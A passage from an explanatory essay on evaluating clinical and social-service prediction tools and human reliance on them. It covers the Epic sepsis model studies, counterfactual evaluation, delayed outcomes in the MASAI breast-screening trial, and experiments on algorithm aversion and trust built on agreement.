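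Calibration, the other common check, has the same problem. A tool is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk deteriorate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a tool which is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment has made no difference to outcomes. Doctors either treat the same patients as before or have changed treatment only where it has no effect.

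These results apply to a simple case in which the tool sorts patients into two groups and doctors previously treated everybody or nobody. Most hospitals were already treating some patients and not others, so they can't determine harm or benefit directly from the table. The general warning still holds, because in simulations, using harmful models raised their AUC by more than 0.1 in some cases, even without extreme treatment effects.

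### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to many American hospitals, offers a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), though it generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

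Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of their paper, raise the possibility that results like Michigan's arise because the alerts were useful enough to lower the model's score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the 2021 study left out hospitalisations in which staff could have received an alert, so this is unlikely to explain the Michigan result. Doctors acting on their own suspicions may still have stopped some infections from becoming sepsis, and the model's warnings about those patients would count as false alarms.

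A different effect of doctors' decisions made the model look better than it was. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could do well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

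Kamran and colleagues tested this on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps detect sepsis) as a sign that a clinician had recognised the problem. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then scored the model three times, each time counting fewer of its predictions.

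| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of alerts that were right | Share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Part of the drop occurred because less is known about a patient early on, which makes prediction harder. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also did worse when predicting earlier, but its AUC fell only from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The difference suggests that Epic's model had been relying on doctors' orders.

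If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon and an alert arrives at one o'clock, the order matches the alert, but the doctor didn't rely on it. A researcher who checks only whether flagged patients got antibiotics would count this as correct reliance. Hospital records don't show what the doctor judged before the advice arrived. The closest substitute is the time of the first order, so a fair score has to start from that time.

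### Tests of the revised version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. As of August 2025, 95 health-care organisations were using it, and more than 100 still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians had recognised sepsis. The new version outperformed the original at every site. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

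The alerts were live during that test, so they could affect the sepsis labels used to score the model. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore turn a patient with failing organs into a recorded case of sepsis, making the prediction come true without any change in the patient's health. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They point out that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rate could also have stayed steady if alerts added as many recorded cases as early treatment prevented.

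A silent test avoids the problem by running the model without showing anyone its scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this for 198,494 visits to hospitals around Boston and found an AUC of 0.89. The AUC did not drop when they kept only predictions made before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, probably partly because they also used cultures and antibiotics to time the onset of sepsis. For predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75, which is still well above chance.

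Measured performance also depends heavily on whether evaluators count patients or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran another silent test, using a version of the model without local retraining. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. It fell to 0.62 when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

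The revised model is clearly better than the original, and it isn't just copying the doctors. But a silent test can't show whether alerts help patients, because nobody acts on them. It doesn't fully recover Y⁰ either, because doctors still treat patients on their own judgement. Doctors may also want to act much sooner than the label implies. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the official onset.

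### Estimating what would have happened

Counterfactual evaluation tries to score a tool against Y⁰ for everyone, including the people who received the action. It starts by imputing their missing Y⁰ from similar people who did not receive the action. Suppose doctors treat only 70 of the 100 patients flagged by the good warning, mostly those with severe symptoms.

| Symptoms | Patients | Treated, and deteriorated | Untreated, and deteriorated | Estimate if nobody were treated |
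|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60 | 15 of 50 | 6 of 10 | 60% of 60 = 36 |
| Mild | 40 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 10% of 40 = 4 |
| All | 100 | 16 of 70 | 8 of 30 | 40 |

When scored against the recorded outcomes, the warning is right in 24 of 100 cases. Counting only untreated patients gives 8 of 30, or 27%, which is also too low because most of them had mild symptoms. Using untreated patients with the same symptoms to estimate how the treated patients would have fared without treatment gives the true figure of 40%.

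Real data have hundreds of features, so Coston and colleagues use two statistical models, one for a person's risk without the action and one for the chance that the person receives it. The estimate for each person is

predicted risk + (actual outcome − predicted risk) / chance of no action

where the second term applies only to people who did not receive the action. The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer on average in large samples if either model is right. Suppose the risk model wrongly gives severe patients a 50% risk. It then expects 30 of the 60 to deteriorate. Among the 10 untreated it expected 5 and there were 6, an error of 1. Severe patients had a one-in-six chance of going untreated, so the correction is 1 ÷ (1/6) = 6, which brings the total back to 36. If the risk model had been right, the error would have been zero, and a mistake about the one-in-six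 chance would have done no damage.

Three assumptions hold this up:

- Treating one person doesn't change another person's outcome.
- The data include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome.
- Every type of person had some chance of going without the action.

Nobody can test the second assumption from the data. It fails if doctors choose whom to treat partly by how ill patients look, which the data don't record, just as imputation failed when only the judge could see the gang tattoos. A doctor's private knowledge is the best reason to depart from the advice, but it also makes the answer key unreliable.

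Coston and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, for which they knew both potential outcomes. The bad outcome occurred in 17% of cases but would have occurred in 40% without any action. Ordinary scoring ranked a model trained on the recorded outcomes above one trained to predict Y⁰, although the second model was better at the task.

They found the same reversal with more than 30,000 calls to the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County. Two models predicted whether a new report would follow within six months. One learned from all calls, the other only from calls that the county had not investigated. The first looked better on recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual evaluation favoured the second, because the first had learned to give low scores to families whose risk an investigation had reduced. If each model had selected half the calls for investigation, about the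 county's actual rate, the first would have caught just over half of the cases that had ended with a child's removal from home, and the second 73%.

The hotline data include the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger, which makes the second assumption more believable than it would be with administrative records alone. The check against removals assumes that social workers were right about which children to remove, so it supports the result but doesn't prove it.

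Ignoring potential outcomes can also make a fair tool look biased. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where every pupil who gets a tutor passes, but tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms about boys. A teacher who corrected this apparent bias would make the model worse.

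### When only a randomised trial will do

Researchers need patients whom doctors treated in spite of the harmful forecast to find out that it was wrong about 30 patients. If doctors follow the tool every time, there are no such patients, and no statistical method can make up for the missing data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how this could happen with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, and the model puts patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that group. Their survival may then get worse because they can't have the machine. If ECMO improves enough to save them, nobody will notice unless some doctors override the rule.

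A trial is also necessary when unrecorded facts drive the decisions, or when a hospital wants to know whether its staff do better with the tool. Comparing patients before and after the tool's introduction is weaker, because other things change at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get access to the tool and comparing what happens to their patients. In such a trial of the harmful forecast, of every 100 flagged patients, all 100 would die under doctors who followed it and 70 under doctors who never saw it and treated everyone, a difference of 30 deaths that no accuracy score would show. The comparison works only if doctors without the tool still offer the treatment, so it is best to run the trial before the tool's forecasts become accepted practice.

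A small trial of this kind has tested Epic's model, though it randomised patients rather than caregivers. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, clinicians at one emergency department saw the alerts for 285 patients, while the system hid them for another 313. The alerts led to faster antibiotics. Case Western Reserve University also reports more days alive and out of hospital. The hospital, MetroHealth in Cleveland, was still using the original version of the model, whose predictions before treatment began were no better than guessing in Michigan. Patients and working practices differ between the two places, and a trial of 598 people is small enough that chance could have affected the results considerably. Still, the trial provides direct evidence of how the alerts affected patients, which the accuracy studies cannot.

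Even a perfect medical trial, like the trial of bail advice in Dane County, measures only an average. If doctors treat all 100 patients flagged by the good warning, 80 stay well. A trial can establish that about 20 of them stay well because of the treatment and that the other 60 would have been fine without it. By an outcome-graded standard, the doctors relied on the warning correctly for the 20 and too much for the 60, but nobody can tell which patients are in which group.

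## When the outcome arrives years later

A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient with an infection got worse. A company may need three years to find out whether a new employee was a good choice, and a breast-screening programme may need two to find out which women had a cancer that its radiologists did not report. Delay causes problems even if the record is eventually complete and correct. Few cases have a known result at any one time, and people struggle to connect a result with the decision behind it. By the time the result arrives, the tool or the population may have changed, and the staff who made the decision may have left.

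### How many disagreements it takes

Suppose a worker wants to know whether a tool is a better judge than they are when the two disagree. Each case has two possible answers, so if neither is better, the tool will be right in 50% of disagreements. If it is really right in 60%, the number of resolved disagreements needed to tell the difference is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

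The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5% (in a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A worker with 40 disagreements a year needs nearly five years to accumulate 194 of them. If each outcome takes two years to arrive, the last one will arrive after almost seven years.

| Tool is right in | Disagreements needed | Years to gather them | Years until the last result |
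|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 194 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 55% | 783 | 19.6 | 21.6 |

The worker has to keep making decisions in the meantime. After three years they have faced 120 disagreements and know the results of only the 40 from the first year. A tool that is right 60% of the time has about a one in eight chance of being right in half or fewer of those 40.

Learning *when* to trust the tool takes even longer. If the worker suspects that the tool performs differently on one kind of case, and that kind makes up a quarter of disagreements, the same test takes more than 19 years of work.

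### What pooling solves and what it hides

Ten workers together have 400 disagreements a year, so they gather 194 in about six months. They still have to wait two years for the last results, which brings the total to two and a half years instead of seven.

The pooled figure can mislead if the workers differ. Suppose five are experienced and five are new.

| | Disagreements | Tool right | Worker right |
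|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| New workers | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| All | 400 | 240 | 160 |

The tool is right in 60% of disagreements, so a manager might tell everybody to follow it, which would give 240 right answers. If only the new workers followed the tool and the experienced ones kept to their own judgement, there would be 280. The manager can find this out by splitting the data, but has to think of the right split, and experience may matter less than the type of case or the time of day.

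A compromise is partial pooling, in which statisticians move each worker's figure toward the group's average, and move it further when the worker has few results. Suppose the tool's true success rate averages 60% across workers, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the tool was right in 16 of one worker's 40 disagreements with it, the raw rate is 40%, but the best estimate for that worker is about 47%.

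### Old results and new circumstances

A late result may be weak evidence of whether the earlier decision was sound. An interval cancer is a breast cancer found between screening rounds, after radiologists had cleared the previous mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with such cancers. The radiologists found no abnormality in 82 cases. A radiologist who learns of an interval cancer and concludes that they misread the mammogram would therefore usually be wrong.

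Linking also depends on the worker having written down a first judgement before seeing the advice. Without that record, nobody can tell two years later whether the worker and the tool disagreed. If lost records and later events reverse 20% of results at random, a tool that is right in 60% of disagreements will appear right in 56%. The number of cases needed then rises from 194 to 543, which is more than 13 years of one worker's disagreements.

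Tools change while their outcomes are pending. Allegheny County's child-protection tool, which predicts removal from home within two years, was on version 3 less than three years after its launch. If a developer updates a tool every year and outcomes take two years to arrive, every result is about a version no longer in use.

Staff also change during the wait. If a fifth of workers leave each year, 36% will have gone before the results of their first decisions arrive, and only about 22% will stay for the 6.9 years the full test takes. The organisation can keep the results on file, but their replacements will have no experience of the tool.

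### What people learn from poor feedback

Workers form an opinion of a tool long before they have 194 results. Research had found that clinicians' predictions could have low or even zero validity, and in a 1978 paper the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth explored how people can stay confident in such poor judgement. They summarise the argument in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). People test their judgement against the outcomes they see, but they usually see outcomes only for the cases they accepted. How good those outcomes look also depends on how common success is, how many cases people accept, and what they do for the accepted cases afterwards. In the 1978 paper's formal model, people could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

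Suppose 80% of applicants would do well in a job, and good mentoring would help half of the rest do well too. A manager who hires by tossing a coin will see 90% of new employees do well. If the manager instead uses a tool that is no better than the coin, 90% of the people hired on its advice despite the manager's doubts will do well, which seems a good reason to trust it. But 90% of those hired against its advice will also do well, which seems a good reason to override it. Comparing the two rates would show that the advice was worthless, but each rate looks good by itself, and the manager never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

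In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein the skill of people such as firefighters, so they were surprised to agree on most of the answer. Signs that the person can notice must have a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. An experienced nurse who senses that a newborn has an infection meets both conditions. A stock picker fails the first, because any reliable public sign that a share will rise is already reflected in its price.

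People can feel sure of their judgement even when these conditions are not met. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein also note that the same person can be skilled at one task and not at another. Psychotherapists and financial analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but the feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

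Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise in general should also apply to deciding when to trust a tool, because people learn that judgement by experience too. The tool's mistakes must come with some sign that the worker can recognise, such as a blurred image or an unusual family. If bad advice looks like good advice, workers can learn from experience how often the tool is right but not when to override it. They must also find out quickly and clearly whether each decision to follow or override was right, which is impossible when the outcome takes two years. Workers who have watched a tool do well on tasks with quick outcomes may also trust it on tasks with slow ones, where they have no such evidence.

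Workers who wait years for an outcome may still have good reason to follow the tool's advice, even though they can't learn this from their own cases. Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms beat people where the signs are weak, largely because algorithms use those signs consistently.

### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they use it. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. The classic example of a wicked environment is that of an early twentieth-century New York doctor who felt patients' tongues and then predicted typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor's hands were spreading the disease.

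The table lists four kinds of mismatch from the paper, with the paper's hiring examples, and adds a parallel for someone learning to use a tool.

| Mismatch | In hiring | In learning to trust a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases are missing | The company never hires applicants with low test scores | The worker sees results only after following a warning |
| The cases have changed | Strong graduates stop applying and the manager doesn't know | The tool now gets referrals from a different district |
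| The decision affects the result | New employees get special help | Treatment prevents what the tool predicted |
| The lesson rests on something irrelevant | The manager goes by physical appearance | The worker goes by how polished the display looks |

In a wicked environment, more cases may only make people more confident in the wrong lesson. Having too few results doesn't make an environment wicked, because more cases would solve that problem, and pooling provides them.

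Hogarth and colleagues suggest building kind environments. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people who watched the outcomes of a chance process one after another then gave quite accurate answers to problems that people typically get wrong. An employer could do something similar by having staff work through 200 old disagreements from an archive and see the outcome straight after each decision. They would get in a few days the feedback that otherwise takes seven years. However, the archive would have to include outcomes for cases decided both ways, and staff would be learning about an old version of the tool.

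### Early substitutes for late outcomes

Researchers who can't wait often use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later one. A company might use a six-month review in place of performance after three years. In 2019, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed combining several early measures into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the late outcome. Analysts first use old records that include both the early measures and the late outcome to work out how the measures predict the outcome. They then apply that formula to the people in a new trial and compare the average prediction for those with the tool and those without it.

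Suppose that in the old records, 80% of employees who passed the review did well after three years, compared with 30% of those who failed it. In a new trial, 60% of people hired without a tool pass the review, and 70% of people hired with it pass.

without the tool: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

with the tool: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

The index predicts a gain of five points, two and a half years before anyone can check it.

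Using an index of early results to estimate the late outcome is valid only if people with the same early results are equally likely to do well later, whether or not they were hired with the tool. The link between early and late results must also be the same now as in the old records. Suppose the tool tends to pick people who impress reviewers and then lose interest, so that only 70% of the people hired with it who pass the review do well later. If 70% of these hires pass, and 30% of those who fail do well later, the true figure with the tool is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. The tool then makes hiring slightly worse, although the index showed an improvement.

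In the NHS-Galleri trial of a blood test for many types of cancer, an encouraging early measure was not matched by a clear improvement in the main outcome. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from GRAIL on the topline findings* that the company emphasised more diagnoses at stages I and II and fewer at stage IV. But the trial's main goal was to reduce stages III and IV combined, and there was no statistically significant reduction. There may still have been a small one, but anyone who assumed that more early diagnoses meant fewer late ones would have announced a success that the trial did not establish.

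Like a randomised trial, a surrogate index estimates an average effect, so it can't show which single decisions were right.

### The MASAI trial

The best-documented case of waiting for a late outcome is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they could also display marks around suspicious spots after first looking at the mammogram without them. Radiologists made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for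 further tests.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which needed at least two years of follow-up. These cancers are also rare, at fewer than two per 1,000 women. The researchers calculated that they needed to enroll 100,000 women for at least an 80% chance of showing that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers.

| Published | Measure, per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard | What the result supported |
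|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 | Detection had not fallen to an unsafe level |
| February 2025 | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | Radiologists with AI found more cancers |
| January 2026 | Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | Any rise was under 20%, and a fall was unproven |

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported a safety check on the first 80,000 women in their trial. They worried that replacing most second readings with software would cause cancers to be missed, and they could have stopped the trial if detection had dropped to 3 per 1,000 women. Detection stayed above that limit, and radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. They found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the standard double-reading group, but the difference could have been due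 to chance (p = 0.052).

By February 2025, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues could report on everyone in the trial, in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a 29% increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate of false alarms was about the same. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

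That was good news, but nobody could yet tell what would have happened to those 76 women without the AI. Some of the cancers might have caused symptoms within two years, the next mammogram might have caught others in time, and some might never have done any harm. Only finding the first group early would reduce the number of interval cancers. Lång and colleagues had already given a reason for caution. Tomosynthesis, a more elaborate form of breast imaging, finds more cancers than mammography, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

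The main result came almost five years after the first woman joined the trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported rates that correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below the researchers' preset limit of 1.2, so the AI-supported method passed their test. But the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no reduction. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) said that AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction", which is too strong. An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gave the same figure and called it nonsignificant.

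The early measure therefore suggested a plausible direction for the effect but was a poor guide to its size. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were found between screenings (interval cancers). Gommers and colleagues also reported that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Much of that rise follows from the extra detections alone. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%.

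### What the Swedish radiologists could learn

The trial also shows that radiologists get faster feedback on the warnings they act on than on those they dismiss. Transpara flagged the riskiest examinations, about 1% of the total, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the first analysis, they recalled 189 of the 490 women flagged. Of those 189, 136 had cancer, so the radiologists would soon learn that 72% of the warnings they acted on were right, but they would get no such feedback on the 301 they dismissed.

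Hernström and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback may have affected reliance. The advantage in cancer detection grew from 20% in the first analysis to 29% in the second, perhaps because radiologists had got used to the software and trusted it more after seeing the test results of recalled women. This is a guess, since nobody measured trust. If it is right, the radiologists learned from the kind of selective feedback that Einhorn and Hogarth described, though the lesson may have been a good one.

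Follow-up eventually provides some evidence on whether radiologists were right to dismiss a warning. In the full trial, they dismissed about 400 of 655 warnings. Even if all 82 interval cancers in the AI group had occurred in those 400 women, about 80% of the dismissals would not have been followed by one. Some of those dismissals could still have been mistakes, because a cancer found at the next routine mammogram doesn't count as an interval cancer.

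All these results concern version 1.7.0 of the software. Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions on them and compare the output with the known outcomes. That would show which cancers a new version flags, but not whether radiologists would act on its warnings.

### More suggestions than tests

In scientific research, the delay can come from a shortage of tests rather than from the disease, as it does in breast screening. If AI speeds up proposing ideas but not the experiments that check them, untested hypotheses accumulate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes experimental validation as expensive and time-consuming, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

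Suppose a tool suggests 100 hypotheses a year and a laboratory can test 60. The backlog grows by 40 a year and reaches 200 after five years. At that point, a new suggestion at the end of the queue has to wait more than three years to be tested. If the tool becomes twice as productive, the laboratory still gets only 60 results a year to judge it by.

Scientists also test the ideas they find promising first, so the suggestions they doubt, where they and the tool disagree, stay at the back of the queue. The laboratory may learn that the tool's suggestions are usually right when its scientists like them too. But to find out whether to trust the tool over their own doubts, the scientists would have to use some of the 60 tests on ideas they expect to fail.

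## How people judge advice when they cannot see results

Scientists with a three-year queue of untested hypotheses have to decide now how far to trust the tool that suggested them. Without results, people judge a tool mainly by how often it agrees with them and whether they can check its answers themselves. The best-known experiments on trust in algorithms provide little evidence about this situation because participants saw results within seconds.

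### Turning against an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in all. In one, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past applicants had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. The first group made 15 forecasts and saw the model's forecast and the true result after each. The second made forecasts and saw the results, but not the model's forecasts. The third saw the model's forecasts and the results, but made no forecasts of its own. The fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then moved on to ten new applicants and could earn a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result. Before starting, they had to choose whether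 their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen how a model performed were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat their own forecasts. The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments, so avoiding it cost them money on average. Seeing the model perform had the same effect when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. The researchers argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, drivers may stop using a GPS that chose a bad detour, but forgive themselves for choosing one.

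This aversion depends on seeing errors. People who had not seen the model's results were more willing to choose it, and workers whose outcomes are hidden or late are mostly in the same position. The measure of success in the admissions task included promotions and pay rises two years after graduation, so a real admissions officer would have waited years for feedback that the participants got at once.

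Suppose a tool is wrong in 20% of cases and a worker learns the result in 2% of cases. If the worker is equally likely to learn the result whether the tool is right or wrong, they will see an average of one error in every 250 cases. In practice, workers may see one kind of error more often than another. Hotline workers discover false alarms when they investigate, but they rarely learn of dangers in cases that received low scores, so they could come to distrust high scores while still trusting low ones.

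### Using agreement in place of results

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied what people do when they see no errors. Crowd workers predicted whether someone at a real speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. For each case, they read 22 facts, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer.

In the first experiment, 301 people did 20 tasks. People in a pilot study had felt confident on these tasks and had mostly given the same answer. That popular answer was right on 14 of the 20. Each participant worked with one of three models, each of which was right on a different set of 14 tasks.

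| How often the model gave the popular answer | Model right where most people were right | Model right where most people were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of tasks | 8 of 14 | 6 of 6 |
| 70% of tasks | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 |
| 100% of tasks | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |

Everyone then did ten more tasks on which people tended to feel unsure. Nobody learned whether any answer was right. The three models gave identical advice on these ten tasks, so any difference in reliance had to come from the earlier experience.

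People whose model had always given the popular answer relied on it most. When their first prediction differed from the model's, they switched more often than people whose model had given the popular answer on 40% of tasks (Cohen's d = 0.49). If switching follows a bell curve, a random person from the first group would switch more often than a random person from the second about 64% of the time. The effect on how often final answers matched the model was smaller (d = 0.34). Reliance rose whether the later advice was right or wrong, so agreement with the popular answer made people follow the model more without helping them choose when to follow it.

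The model that people trusted most made all six of the mistakes that most people made, so its advice could not correct any of them. The model they trusted least was right in all six cases, but people rated it as less accurate, less competent and harder to understand.

In the second experiment, 466 people saw the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 tasks. The model had also given the popular answer on either 50% or 80% of tasks. This time only accuracy had a clear effect. People relied more on the model with 80% accuracy. Their final answers matched it more often, by 0.39 standard deviations, and they switched more often, by 0.32. People with the more accurate model relied on it slightly less when it had agreed with them more, but that difference could be due to chance.

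Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves. That doubt would have been reasonable, because a single figure for the model's accuracy also gave them information about their own skill. If a model was right on 16 of 20 tasks and a participant disagreed with it on ten, the participant was right on at most 14 and perhaps on only six. A participant who disagreed with it on four was right on at least 12.

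The third experiment had 402 participants and varied how confident people were likely to feel in the cases where they agreed or disagreed with the model. When people had agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, disagreeing with it on other such cases lowered their reliance (d = 0.27 for switching, 0.28 for matching answers). When they had agreed with it only on cases they felt unsure about, confident disagreements made no clear difference. This suggests a risk that people who feel out of their depth will keep relying on a model even when it contradicts a judgement they feel sure about. But the evidence is weaker than in the other two experiments. The groups turned out to differ in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with it on at most eight of 12 tasks. Dropping people because of what happened after random assignment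 can make the groups differ in other ways.

### When agreement is a sound guide

The formula for how often two equally accurate radiologists agree extends to a person who is right with probability a and an adviser who is right with probability b. If their mistakes are independent,

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A person who is right 80% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time in 74% of cases, and with one who is right 60% of the time in 56%. Judging the advisers by agreement therefore ranks them correctly, but it understates how good the better one is, because that adviser loses credit for correct advice whenever the person is wrong.

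Each extra point of adviser accuracy adds 2a − 1 points of agreement, where a is the person's own accuracy, so people learn more from agreement when they are good at the task. It therefore makes sense for them to pay attention to how confident they feel. Suppose a person is right in 95% of the cases they feel sure about and 65% of the rest. Moving from the 60% adviser to the 90% one raises agreement by 27 points in the confident cases but only 9 points in the others. A person who guesses at random will agree with any adviser half the time, so agreement won't help them judge how accurate an adviser is.

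The method fails when the person and the tool make the same mistakes. If the person is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the tool repeats all 20 of the person's mistakes and makes ten more, the tool agrees with the person in 90 cases but is right in only 70.

| Adviser | Right | Agrees with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, independent mistakes | 60 | 56 |
| Strong, independent mistakes | 90 | 74 |
| Shares the person's mistakes | 70 | 90 |

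The third adviser agrees most often, although it is less accurate than the person. It is wrong in all ten cases where they disagree, so following it can only do harm. A bank could create a similar adviser by training a model on its own officers' past decisions. The officers would find the model reassuring, and they would have no repayment records for the applicants they and the model both wrongly reject.

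### Advisers that share a person's mistakes

Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested the same idea with simulated human advisers. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 0.16 seconds and judged which held more. They then heard an adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

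When the advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants', feedback made no reliable difference. In both groups, advisers who were right 80% of the time influenced people more than those who were right 60% of the time. With only 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect of feedback.

A second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, because it endorsed most of their mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed 60% of the time. People without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. Accuracy did have a small effect on how much they revised their answers. This may be because people felt uneasy about their wrong answers and so were slightly less impressed by an adviser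 who endorsed those answers. Even people with feedback gave advisers some extra credit for agreeing with them.

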